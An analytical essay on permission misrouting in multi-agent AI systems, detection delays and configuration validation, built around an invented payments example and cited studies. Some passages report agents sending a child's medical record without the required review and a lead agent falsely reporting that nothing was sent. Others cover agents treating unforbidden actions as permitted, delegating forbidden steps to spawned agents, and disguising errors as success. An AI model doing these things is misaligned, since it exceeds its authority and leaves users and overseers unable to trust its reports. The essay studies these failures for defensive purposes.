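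This happened in mid-2025, with models that companies have since replaced, but newer models can also go too far to finish a task. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes treats an action as permitted unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it. The Codex file deletions of July 2026 involved the same model. An agent that interprets instructions this way will treat a restricted action as permitted if the handoff leaves out the restriction.

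Reid and colleagues describe a workaround that could hide an agent's missing permission. If the system lets agents create other agents, an agent without the permission might start one that has it and delegate the forbidden step to it.

An agent's final report can remove the user's last chance to discover the error. In another MasDrift run, a school had asked for a child's immunisation record, and the user told the team to have a nurse review the packet before sending it. The lead agent passed on this restriction correctly, but one supervisor below it handed the task to two workers with empty messages, and each worker sent the record to the school. The other supervisor's workers, who had received the restriction, stopped at the draft and asked the user. The lead agent's final report wrongly stated, "Nothing has been sent to Maplewood Elementary."

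A user who read that report would have no reason to check the tool log, which recorded both transmissions. Researchers studying one agent runtime have also found cases where agents turned errors into plausible reports.

### Omissions that pass from role to role

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined how a missing security requirement moves through a team of agents. They gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with one, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. This produced 1,030 usable records of what the agents did, called traces. A trace counted as a silent failure if the code ran and passed the available functional checks, but an automated security check flagged it and a human reviewer confirmed the weakness. The security checks flagged 252 traces, and reviewers confirmed weaknesses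 in 170 of them.

These failures involve insecure code, not misrouted permissions, but they are relevant because in almost half (82) the agents left out a protection the task required. In another 52 the agents introduced a new weakness, and in 36 they included a protection that didn't work properly.

One task required code that would let users fetch files only from a particular folder. The planner agent listed the steps for reading a file and formatting the response but left out the folder restriction. The engineer agent followed the plan, and the reviewer agent approved the code after checking that it did everything in the plan. None of the three agents compared the code with the original requirement.

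Of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent frameworks, 87 began in the planning or design stage, before any agent had written code. That resembles MasDrift's finding that most losses happen at the first handoff. Bai and colleagues suggest that handoffs more reliably preserve what the code should do than what it should prevent.

The study also reports that reviewer agents rarely caught the problem. This finding is hard to interpret because the sample includes only flaws that survived into the final code. If a reviewer agent caught a flaw and the engineer agent fixed it, the trace would not count as a silent failure. The study therefore shows that review can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds.

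Single agents made the same kinds of mistakes. Omissions accounted for 50.9% of their silent failures and 47.0% of those in multi-agent frameworks. On the same tasks, however, omissions occurred in about 9% of multi-agent runs and 6% of single-agent runs. The difference is modest, and the frameworks varied in other ways, so handoffs may have made omissions somewhat more common without being their main cause. The shared model probably mattered too, since at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness on 26 of the tasks.

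### Logs that name the wrong actor

Services commonly record an agent's call as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). An investigator who finds a suspicious payment in such a log can't tell whether a person or an agent made it. Similarly, if three agents share one service account, the log lists all their calls under that account's name, and the investigator can't tell which agent made which call.

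Some detail disappears when a system summarises its own activity. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agent systems, warns that a log entry such as "the agent decided X" no longer identifies who requested the action, which agent planned it and which carried it out. Even a complete set of logs may be hard to use, because each agent has only part of the information. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, since two agents with the same role and model would otherwise be indistinguishable.

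*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes credentials that identify both the agent and the person who delegated authority to it. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found that a log can record one agent's actions under another's name if it takes the sender's name from the message. They also found that giving each agent its own credentials corrected this with little overhead.

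Better credentials would not be enough to reveal the fault in the running example, because the reader would present the payments worker's name along with its key. The log would look more precise but still identify the wrong worker. The system would also have to identify the calling worker independently, for instance by the process that opened the connection, and compare that identity with the name in the credential.

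### A workspace restriction that never took effect

The clearest production example comes from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026), which describes three faults in a company's AI platform. Users of the platform work in separate workspaces that limit which resources they can reach. When a user entered a workspace, the platform was supposed to bind the session to it. Sometimes the binding failed, but the interface still returned the standard success code. The user carried on, believing the workspace's limits applied, while the platform handled each request without them.

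The audit record incorrectly showed that the user's authority had passed to the workspace. An investigator who relied on the record would have concluded that the restriction was in force.

The gateway that checked users' logins had a related fault. If it couldn't bind a session to a workspace, it fell back to a login that was valid across the whole platform. Engineers often design software to keep working when one part fails, and here that practice widened access. The fix for both faults was to refuse entry whenever the binding failed.

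The third fault was that containers, the packaged programs in which agents ran, could present valid credentials even when built from an unverified source. The platform knew which agent a request claimed to come from but couldn't confirm that the agent's software was genuine. The company fixed this by building containers from verified components.

The binding failures fit the definition of privilege misrouting well, because they widened access beyond what anyone intended and the calls still succeeded. Tallam doesn't report how long they lasted, how many users they affected or whether anyone saw data they shouldn't have. All three faults come from one platform, and Tallam acknowledges that they don't prove the paper's general model. None involved an orchestrator handing a task to a worker.

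### Are these old faults in new places?

The binding failures Tallam describes could all occur without a language model. A web application from 2005 could have returned a success code after failing to restrict a session. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and Spark failed to carry an operator's chosen identity through to Hive with no agent involved. Surapani and colleagues state that none of the individual security principles in their review of agent authorization is new. Reid and colleagues note that the confused deputy isn't specific to AI, and that mature standards exist for linking agents to the people responsible for them.

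Some of MasDrift's worst failures also had simple causes. Two of its detailed examples include a handoff with an empty message, which a basic check could have rejected before the worker started. On this view, companies need to apply the access controls they already require of other software, rather than develop a new theory of agent failures.

Yang and colleagues, who survey attacks on multi-agent systems, suggest testing whether a failure remains when the interaction between agents is removed. The test also works for accidents. Most of the failure in Bai and colleagues' study remains, since single agents also left out security requirements. But most of the failure in MasDrift disappears, since the same models with the same tools took unauthorised actions in 0.4% of runs when they worked alone and 11.7% on average when they worked in trees. The difference in instructions may explain part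 of that gap, but an increase of this size is hard to dismiss as a fault that would have occurred anyway.

The answer also depends on the form of misrouting. A wrong credential is almost entirely an ordinary software fault, because the key is never in the model's input and the model can't select it. An over-privileged worker is also an old problem, but an agent that chooses its own steps is more likely than a fixed program to use access it doesn't need. A fixed program that only summarises documents will never call a payment tool that someone gave it by mistake.

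Lost restrictions are the fault that differs most from those in earlier systems. Conventional software also loses settings when translating them from one system to another, but an engineer can usually reproduce the loss and write a test for it. An orchestrator may keep a restriction in one run and omit it in the next, and both messages will read well. Source reduces the problem with an old idea, a check when an agent acts that no intermediary can alter. But writing the rules for that check still requires a language model to interpret the user's request.

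## Why is the delay measured in days?

Three waits make up the detection delay. The fault first has to affect something the system does. A person or a monitor then has to notice some sign of it, and finally someone who can act has to understand what the sign means. A wait can be skipped, as when an auditor reads the faulty setting before it has had any effect. When nobody is looking for the fault, however, the waits usually happen one after another, and shortening one does not shorten the others.

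### Waiting for the trigger

Many faults have no effect until particular conditions occur. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 failures, taken from the bug trackers of five widely used systems, in which part of a program stopped working while the rest carried on. Seventy-one needed a specific condition in the environment, a specific input or a fault in another process. One failure in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work, required a record with a corrupted length field. Another required a second server to hang while it was connecting. Engineers are unlikely to reproduce these conditions in a test before release.

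The length of this wait depends on how people use the system. In the running example, the reader does something it shouldn't about four times a day, so the wait averages six hours. If the orchestrator sent the reader back after a payment only once a year, for the annual audit, the same cache setting could cause no harm for most of a year.

### When users and monitors get different evidence

In one production system, ZooKeeper's clients could no longer write data, but its lead server was still exchanging heartbeats (regular messages that confirm a machine is running) with the other servers. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to a brief network fault combined with a software defect. The heartbeat check showed ZooKeeper as healthy while the programs that relied on ZooKeeper were timing out.

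Engineers call this a gray failure. The component only partly works, and automated checks miss problems that its users experience. The underlying condition is differential observability, meaning that two observers of the same component get different evidence about its state. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) attributes this partly to detection methods that use only one kind of signal from each machine. When Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, users likewise got worse answers while Anthropic's metrics stayed normal.

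Evidence of a gray failure often exists but never reaches anyone who could use it. Huang and colleagues observe that a program that receives an error from another program typically retries, falls back on a stored result or exits. It may log the error, but engineers usually compare logs from different programs only after they know something is wrong. The researchers built Panorama, a tool that adds code to programs so that they immediately report these errors to a shared record of each component's health. Panorama detected all 15 real gray failures the researchers reproduced, each in under seven seconds. Existing detectors caught only one of the 15 within five minutes. *Deepview* describes how Microsoft applied a similar idea to virtual disks in its Azure cloud. Engineers cut detection time to under ten minutes by combining failure reports from all the connected components.

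These results show that a sign can appear very quickly when some component has received an error, but a misrouted permission may produce no error at all. Panorama treats successful requests as evidence of good health, so every misdirected call in the payments example would count in the system's favour.

Silent semantic violations are a closer analogy than gray failures. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, use this term for cases where a system does not behave as promised but there is no crash, timeout or error. They argue that general-purpose checks can reveal a gray failure, but that nobody can recognise a silent violation without knowing what the system was supposed to do. In one of their cases, HDFS had a setting that let new files inherit access rules from the folder above. HDFS masked the inherited permissions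 even with the setting on, so a review of the configuration would have found nothing to correct.

Across the nine systems in that study, silent violations made up an average of 39% of the sampled production failures, ranging from 20% to 57%. Users had reported every one of these violations, so the true share is probably higher. The symptom that prompts a report may also appear well after the violation. In one case, the database MongoDB ignored its cache limit and exceeded it for some time before slowing down enough to cause a problem.

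### What cloud incident studies have measured

Four studies of incidents at Microsoft show that the delay depends heavily on whether a monitor or a person finds the problem. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil et al., 2023) looked at more than 300 services during 2022. Monitors detected 96.7% of recorded incidents. On average, incidents reported by customers took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those found by monitors, and incidents reported by engineers took about ten times as long. The slowest tenth of customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times as long as the average for monitors.

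The paper gives ratios instead of actual times. If a monitor needed ten minutes to detect an incident, a customer's report would arrive after about an hour and three-quarters on average, and the slowest tenth would take more than seven and a half hours. With ratios that large, customers' reports can take hours when monitors take minutes, and sometimes days when the monitors are slow. The ratios come from incidents whose effects somebody eventually noticed, but people may not notice the effects of a misrouted permission.

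Ganatra and colleagues also studied 579 repairs that engineers made to their monitoring after it had missed an incident or caught it late. In 40% of them, nobody had set up a relevant monitor. In another 18%, the system didn't record the necessary data, and in about 13% the monitor used faulty logic, such as a threshold that was too high. Only about 7% of the newly added monitors checked certificates, authorisations or permissions. Permission faults may rarely cause serious incidents, or engineers may seldom discover the ones that do. Of the new monitors, 45% covered behaviour specific to one service. A check that the reader uses only its own key would belong in that group, and no standard set of health checks would include it.

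*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) analysed serious incidents in one large service, which Satarin (2023) identifies as Microsoft Teams in a talk about the paper. Satarin gives figures for 152 incidents. Monitoring worked as intended in 52% of them. In 17%, engineers lacked a monitor or the data for one, and in another 10.5% the monitor had a bug. Incidents caused by code bugs or by failures in other services that Teams relied on took significantly longer to detect than the rest. A faulty credential lookup could belong to either group, depending on who runs it. Authentication failures caused 4.6% of the incidents, or about seven, so the study offers little direct evidence about permissions.

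AI services have relied more than other services on people to find problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of the incidents in other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the model returned invalid output and the service reported no error.

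Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from one of these monitors, which raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. The payments fault would stay far below that threshold even if the monitor could recognise it, because the wrong credential goes out on 0.5% of calls and only 0.02% have a harmful result. Lowering the threshold that far would give engineers too many false alarms about ordinary failures, so a monitor for this fault has to check specifically for the wrong credential.

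More recent figures look somewhat better. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that monitors detected 74% of 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. The improvement may not be real, because the study covers only the servers that run the models, and about three-quarters of its incidents produced a standard server error, which is easy to monitor. Even so, a quarter of April's incidents took more than 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of May's took more than 49. Those times include diagnosis and repair, but they start when the trouble starts, so they leave out any period when the fault was dormant. The study also found that low traffic could delay detection, because a service with few requests gives monitors little data.

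### Signs that nobody understands

Diagnosing a problem is often harder than noticing it. For the 100 partial failures in ZooKeeper and the other four systems, the median time to diagnosis was six days and five hours, though some of the causes were simple. Lou and colleagues give two common reasons: the symptoms misled developers, or the program had recorded too little about what it was doing. Developers had marked the sampled bugs as critical, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain the delay.

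Engineers can also fail to act on an early warning. Ganatra and colleagues describe many outages in which a monitor had already raised a less severe alert, but the engineer on call had no documentation explaining why it had fired and took no action. False alarms make this more likely. In Microsoft's generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Reports from people are also more likely to reach the wrong team first. Chen and colleagues found that about one in seven AI incidents detected by people had to move to another team, compared with about one in eleven detected by monitors.

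In the payments example, a supplier might phone to ask why its address has changed. A clerk could correct the address and close the matter within minutes. An engineer who investigated further would find a log entry under the payments worker's name and might spend the next few days examining the wrong agent.

### Calculating the delay in the payments example

Suppose each of the four harmful actions a day has a 5% chance of being noticed. That gives an average of 0.2 detections a day, so the average delay is five days. The 5% is invented, like the rest of the example, and the calculation only illustrates how the delay depends on its inputs.

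The general formula needs two quantities: *r*, the number of chances per day to notice the fault, and *p*, the probability that someone notices on any one of them. The probability that the fault is still unnoticed after *t* days is

e^(−*r* × *p* × *t*)

The mean delay is 1/(*rp*), the median is about 0.69/(*rp*), and one delay in ten is longer than about 2.3/(*rp*). The formula assumes that the chances arise at random but at a constant average rate, and that noticing or missing one does not affect the next.

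For the payments fault, this gives a median delay of about 3.5 days and a one-in-ten chance of a delay longer than 11.5 days. The mean is five days, because the first harmful action takes an average of six hours to occur and it takes another four and three-quarter days, on average, before somebody notices one. These figures exclude any time needed to understand the sign.

The delay is longer if the actions come in clusters. If the reader performs all four in one session a day, and a person has the same 5% chance of noticing the session as a whole, the mean delay rises to 20 days.

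An automatic check that compares the credential on every call with the calling worker's own can detect a misdirected call whether or not it causes harm. At 100 misdirected calls a day, the first arrives after about 14 minutes on average.

| How the fault could come to light | Chances per day | Probability of noticing each | Mean delay | Median delay | One in ten takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
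| Check of the credential on every call | 100 | 100% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| People notice separate harmful actions | 4 | 5% | 5 days | 3.5 days | 11.5 days |
| People notice a daily session as a whole | 1 | 5% | 20 days | 14 days | 46 days |
| People hardly ever notice | 4 | 0.5% | 50 days | 35 days | 115 days |

Silent failures in one agent runtime lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, a range similar to that of the rows that depend on people. This similarity doesn't confirm the model, because the model's inputs are invented.

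### What turns minutes into days or months

The biggest difference in the table comes from what the observer looks for. The check detects the wrong key directly, while people have to notice one of its rare consequences, and they have only a small chance of noticing each one. The check's advantage depends on its being able to tell reliably which worker made the call and on its alert going to someone who will act on it, both of which the calculation assumes. If that person reads alerts once a day, the 14-minute delay can become most of a day.

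If companies differ in how likely they are to notice harmful actions, a minority of faults can last for months even when the typical delay is a few days. Suppose half of all companies have an attentive accountant who notices 9.5% of the harmful actions, and the other half notice only 0.5%. The average is still 5%. The median delay rises only from 3.5 days to about six, but the mean rises from five days to 26, because the inattentive companies take 50 days on average.

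The chance that someone notices the fault can also change while it persists. It rises if the fault spreads, as happened when a load-balancing change sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It can fall if staff grow used to correcting odd records and stop asking where they come from. It is close to zero when there are no records that would reveal the fault, as when Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without logs of suspicious traffic.

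Higher traffic shortens the delay but does not change the average number of harmful actions before detection. If each action has a 5% chance of being noticed, it takes twenty actions on average for somebody to notice one, however quickly they arrive. A company with ten times as many payments would detect the fault after half a day instead of five days, but its reader would have opened or altered just as many records it should not have been able to reach.

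## Can configuration validation catch the error before release?

Most validation methods would accept the changed cache setting in the running example, because its value is legal, every credential exists, and each worker's written policy is correct. One short test would catch the error, but somebody has to know that it is needed. The methods below are in rough order from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones use more information about the system around the setting.

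### Types and schemas

The simplest check compares each setting with a schema, which lists the type and range of values that each option accepts. A port, for example, must be a whole number from 0 to 65535. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) breaks rules like this to create faulty test files. Its rule for file permissions shows the limits of a schema. The rule accepts any value from 000 to 777, so a checker would reject 888 as impossible but accept 777, which lets every user of the machine read, change and run the file.

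*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) collects 64 real failures that followed configuration changes in five cloud systems. Three came from a value of the wrong type and 12 from a value outside the permitted range, so type and range checks would have caught roughly a quarter of them.

In the payments system, the schema allows the cache to index credentials by workflow and role or by workflow alone. The engineer chose workflow alone, so the configuration passes the check.

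### Rules that engineers write

Engineers can also write rules about how settings relate to one another. *ConfValley* (Huang, Bolosky and colleagues, 2015) introduced a small language for this and tried it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One rule requires an address to lie within its cluster's range, and another requires a load balancer to exist if any route points to one. The language replaced more than 3,300 lines of Azure's checking code with 109, and it checked nearly two million settings in under nine minutes. Handwritten rules found eight errors in current Azure configurations, including two lists that should have been the same length.

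A rule in this style could catch the cache fault by requiring the cache to file credentials by role whenever the workers in a workflow have different ones. But an engineer who had thought of that rule would probably not have made the change. *Configuration Testing* (Xu and Legunsen, 2019) argues that a complete set of rules would take too much work to write, because a single option can have several subtle constraints. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their language expresses complex, dynamic requirements poorly.

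### Rules learned from other sources

Several tools are designed to spare engineers from writing validation rules. ConfValley can infer rules from existing settings with 70% to 80% accuracy. On three sets of Azure configurations, its inferred rules produced 43 warnings, of which 11 were false alarms. One real error was an empty setting for the number of copies to keep, a mistake that had caused incidents before.

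*ConfInLog* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes configuration rules from the error messages in a program's source code. The web server Apache, for instance, has a message that a certain folder setting must be an absolute path or "none". The tool found between 22 and 163 rules in each of seven systems, about 60% of which an earlier method could not infer. The researchers proposed 67 corrections to the systems' documentation, and developers had confirmed the rules in 29 of them when the paper appeared. *ConfSeer* (Jain, 2015) instead checks a customer's settings against known problems described in support articles.

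EnCore learns from the settings, files and accounts on other installations. According to *Software Configuration Learning and Recommendation*, the thesis that describes it, EnCore found 37 previously unknown misconfigurations in 25 public machine images on Amazon's cloud and 24 in 22 images from a private cloud.

A tool like EnCore might flag the cache setting if most similar companies filed credentials by role, but the warning would be weak. Xu and Legunsen point out that an unusual value may be deliberate and that a common one may be a default someone wrongly kept. They add that a company whose own team manages all its configurations often has no independent examples to learn from. ConfInLog would have no error message to analyze, since the cache doesn't produce one for a legal option.

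Huang and colleagues arrange constraints in levels, from type and range up to intent, such as the requirement that an address "points to correct component". Their tool inferred thousands of rules about types, ranges and consistency but none about intent, which is the kind of constraint the cache fault violated.

### Running the software with the new values

A configuration test runs the software's own tests with the values that engineers are about to deploy. Xu and Legunsen give an example from HDFS, which needs a private key to take over from a failed server. A validator would have to check that the key file exists, that the program can open it and that its contents have the right format. The configuration test uses the key to open a session, so it fails if any of those conditions isn't met.

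Sun and colleagues automated this for five systems with a tool that makes existing tests read the production settings. Some tests only work with one particular value, so the tool first tries a few other valid values and excludes any setting whose change breaks the test. It produced 7,974 configuration tests.

Tests made this way caught 51 of the 64 real failures without further changes, and 62 after the researchers edited some of the tests by hand, mostly to remove hard-coded values. Eleven of the 62 failures came from valid settings that exposed a bug elsewhere, so checking the value alone could not have caught them.

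The results were weaker for 1,055 planted errors, of which the unedited tests missed 300. For 184 of those, no test triggered the error's effect, and for 42, a test triggered the effect but didn't check for it. The other 74 had no visible effect because the system corrected or masked them.

Of the 62 real failures the tests caught, 58 raised an exception and one made the program hang. Only the other three were caught by comparing the program's behaviour with the correct result. A misrouted credential raises no exception, so only that kind of comparison could detect it. A test modelled on the HDFS example would pass with either the reader's key or the payments key, because both open a session with the service.

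### Language models as reviewers

Lian and colleagues built Ciri, which uses a language model to review a configuration file. The prompt contains the file, relevant code and four worked examples, three with an error and one without. Ciri runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most common answer.

With Claude 3 Opus, Ciri detected 45 of the 51 real misconfigurations in the collection that Sun and colleagues used, while the unedited configuration tests detected 41. Ciri took under a minute per file, compared with between 20 minutes and nearly four hours for the tests. Ciri also found values that the tests passed even though the software had silently replaced them with a default.

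Eight models were asked to name the faulty setting in tests using generated errors from ten systems. They found 55% to 83% of the errors (recall), but only 40% to 60% of their warnings were right (precision). Half the files in this experiment contained an error, which makes precision look higher than it would if errors were rarer. Claude 3 Sonnet, the best model at judging whole files, wrongly flagged about 28% of the correct ones. If one file in 100 had an error, a reviewer with that record would raise about 33 false alarms for every error it found, and engineers would soon stop reading its warnings.

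Accuracy also depended on the kind of error. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Kind of error | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of value | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Wrong relation between two values | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Option that does not exist in this version | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Setting that conflicts with a switch elsewhere | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

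The last row is closest to the cache fault, because filing by workflow is wrong only when the workers have separate credentials. In one such case, the models did not flag a schedule for renewing login tokens in a system where secure login was off.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable, but the newer studies measure easier or different tasks. In *SmartHomeSecure* (2026), three of four models flagged the planted errors in all 100 smart-home files. Every file contained an error, so the test could not measure false alarms. The fourth model reported no errors in 12 files, even though the prompt for each included the error, which an ordinary program had found. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) covers repair in Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs. All five models corrected more than 80% of errors once the researchers told them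 what type of error to look for.

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) is more relevant to the cache. The best of the nine models it tested almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, although they had more trouble finding every fault as the number of faults grew. A model shown only the one-line change to the cache would have no basis for flagging it. A current model might well spot the problem if it were also given the role definitions and the cache's code.

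### Proving what a policy allows

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a tool called Zelkova that can prove properties of access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) explains how it works. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny an action on a resource, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula, along with a second policy that sets the limit of what anyone should be able to do. It then searches for a request that the first policy allows and the second forbids. If no such request can exist, the limit holds for every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

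One example policy lets everybody read a university course's files but denies students the exam answers. Whoever writes such a policy is presumably thinking only of students, but people outside the university aren't students, so they can read the answers. Another policy is meant to accept messages only from a named source, but it checks the source only if the message gives one, so a message without a source gets through.

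Zelkova answers 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services call it millions of times a day. Backes and colleagues do not report how many dangerous policies it has stopped.

In the payments system, Zelkova could prove that the reader's policy excludes bank details and that the payments worker's policy includes them. Neither result would reveal the fault, because the cache determines which policy applies to a call. However, comparing the two policies with Zelkova would show that the payments credential permits everything the reader's does. This older weakness hides the fault, and the company could then fix it by narrowing the payments credential.

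### A test that would fail

The following test needs a staging system with the new cache setting, a test invoice and a separate credential for each role:

1. Start one workflow that includes both the payments worker and the reader.
2. Have the payments worker pay the test invoice, which leaves its credential in the cache.
3. Before that credential expires, have the reader fetch the receipt in the same workflow.
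4. Check that the reader's call carried the reader's credential.

With the old setting, the cache finds the reader's credential under the reader's role, and the test passes. With the new one, it finds the payments credential under the workflow, and step 4 fails. Small changes to the test would hide the fault:

| Version of the test | Result with the faulty setting |
|---|---|
| The reader fetches a receipt in a workflow of its own | Passes |
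| The reader works first, then the payments worker pays | Passes, because the payments worker always obtains a fresh credential |
| Both workers share one test credential | Passes, because there is no wrong key to use |
| The payments worker pays, then the reader fetches the receipt, and the test checks for success | Passes |
| The same sequence, and the test checks which credential the reader used | Fails |

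Research on other software suggests that tests should keep the differences between components, even though shared test credentials are easier to manage. In *Finding Heterogeneous-Unsafe Configuration Parameters in Cloud Systems*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2021) adapted unit tests so that machines in a simulated cluster could have different settings. They found 41 settings in five systems that were unsafe when their values differed between machines. A test that gives every machine the same configuration can't find these faults.

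The payments system has only two roles with credentials, so engineers could test both orders by hand, but a system with 20 such roles has 380 ordered pairs. It would be easier to add a check to every existing test that involves several workers, confirming that each call carries the credential of the role making it. The tool that Sun and colleagues built reruns only the tests that read a changed setting, so a change to the cache would trigger the relevant ones automatically. The check still depends on at least one test running the sequence of work that triggers the error. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, most of the missed errors had effects that no test exposed.

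### Permissions that change after the check

An engineer who wants to apply these methods to agents may first have trouble finding a usable tool. Liu and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on finding and diagnosing misconfigurations and could obtain only 11 of the tools. Seven of those were no longer maintained, and nine worked only with particular software.

The bigger difficulty is that an agent system assembles some permissions while it runs, whereas a database's settings are complete before it starts. The orchestrator picks the worker, may create a new one, and triggers a credential lookup that depends on earlier calls. A validator can check each part beforehand but not every combination that the orchestrator might produce. Ordinary operating-system controls don't solve this problem, according to *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a security layer beneath agents.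 Agents often identify themselves with a name that nothing verifies, and when one agent gives another wider powers, the operating system treats the exchange as a normal message between programs.

A tool list can also change after somebody has approved it. Suppose the reader may use everything on the supplier-records server, and next month the server's owner adds a tool that merges duplicate suppliers. The reader can now alter records, even though nobody at the payments company has edited a file. AWS handles a similar problem by rerunning Zelkova whenever a customer creates a resource or changes its policy. Agent developers could rerun their checks too, but because the change happens on a machine they don't control, they would have to fetch the server's tool list regularly and compare it with the approved version.

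Restrictions written in prose are even harder to validate before release. A schema can require a handoff to include a "restrictions" field, but it can't check whether "complete the batch" faithfully summarizes the user's request. A language model could compare the two texts, but only after the orchestrator has written the message, long after release.

Every method also needs a statement of what the company intended, and often nobody has written one. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (HCSS, 2020), a conference talk about a service built on Zelkova, lists "getting users to specify correctness" as one difficulty its developers faced. They settled on showing customers a compact summary of what each policy allows, which works when the customer can recognise a wrong entry. A summary for the payments system would correctly show that the payments worker can read bank details,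 but it would not mention the cache.

### Typed roles and policies as code

Developers could close some of these gaps by writing more of their requirements in a form that software can check. A typed role definition would state which actions the reader may take, which credential it must use and which fields every handoff to it must contain. Policy-as-code means keeping the access rules in files that engineers review and test like any other code. Under both practices, the instruction "issue nothing until the user approves" would become an approval field that the payment tool checks. An orchestrator could still set the field to "granted" by mistake, so only the user's approval screen should be able to change it.

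Written policies would also make attenuation testable. Zelkova works by checking whether one policy allows anything that another forbids, and the same check would show whether a worker has received more authority than its orchestrator had. At 160 milliseconds each, checks on all 20,000 of the payments company's daily delegated calls would take less than an hour of computing time a day.

The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. Zelkova's record shows that precise analysis of written policies is practical on a very large scale, but those policies govern cloud resources and don't cover a user's instructions to an agent. The MasDrift defences reduced unauthorised actions by agents, but the stricter one, whose rules a model wrote for each request, also blocked much useful work. Role definitions that engineers write and refine over months might block less, but they would miss restrictions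 that apply to a single request.

Typed roles would not prevent the cache fault, because the cache could return the wrong key even if every definition were correct. They would make the two-role test easier to write and apply widely, because each definition would name the credential expected at step 4. The test would also need a reliable way to tell which worker made the call. Zou and colleagues propose cryptographic identities that tie each agent to its code and to whoever authorised it. The test could compare that identity with the credential.

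## Can canary releases and planted test requests catch it?

The two-role test works only if an engineer thinks of the right sequence of calls. A canary release applies the change to real traffic, which will eventually contain that sequence even if nobody has thought of it. But in the payments example, the change would almost certainly pass an ordinary canary, which compares failures and delays, because the misdirected calls succeed on time. A canary that checked the credential on each call would probably catch the fault within a day. A planted test request can find the fault on the first attempt, but only if it follows the path where the fault occurs.

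### How a canary release works

Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines the canary as the part of the service that receives a change, and the control as the rest. Both handle live traffic at the same time for a limited period. If engineers instead changed the whole system on a Monday and compared it with the weekend before, they could mistake a shift in users' habits for an effect of the release.

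Suppose a new version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, it raises the overall error rate to only 1%, which spares most users but may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Engineers therefore record metrics for the canary and the control separately, so that they can see the 20% failure rate.

The canary also has to run long enough to receive a representative sample of requests, and it needs a larger sample when requests are more varied. A company that releases 20 times a day can't wait a week for each result. Google advises against running several canaries at once because their effects may mix.

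Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Its first choices for a simple web service are response codes and response times. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for an open-source release tool, recommends latency, errors and saturation (how close a system is to its capacity). If the canary's results differ too much from the control's, the release tool pauses or reverses the change, or alerts a person.

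Facebook built these steps into the system that distributes its settings. According to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015), its engineers changed the configuration thousands of times a day. Each change went through automatic validation and code review, and some were also tested in a sandbox. A canary then followed a written plan, called a canary spec, that listed the machines to use, the metrics to compare and the conditions for passing. A plan might start with 20 servers, continue with a cluster of thousands, and require that users of the changed servers click on links nearly as often as everyone else. The canary took about ten minutes, and the change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds.

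A review of the paper, also called *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), questions whether such a short test would catch slow problems such as memory leaks, or harm to other applications. Facebook, now Meta, still uses short canaries. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), two of its engineers describe running them for 10 to 15 minutes on test machines, then for ten minutes across a region. Some services take longer to pick up new settings, so Meta gives them a couple of hours. Others read certain settings only when they start, so a canary can end before a change to those settings takes effect. Meta deliberately restarts some of these services, but the two engineers still consider the problem unsolved.

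The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. But canaries also produce false alarms, which add up when one change triggers several canary specs. In an invented example from @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account of Meta's system, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three specs and a 23% chance of passing six. Skipping the least reliable of the six raises that 23% to 76%. Meta finds unreliable specs by running them on a setting that no service reads, so any failure must be a false alarm.

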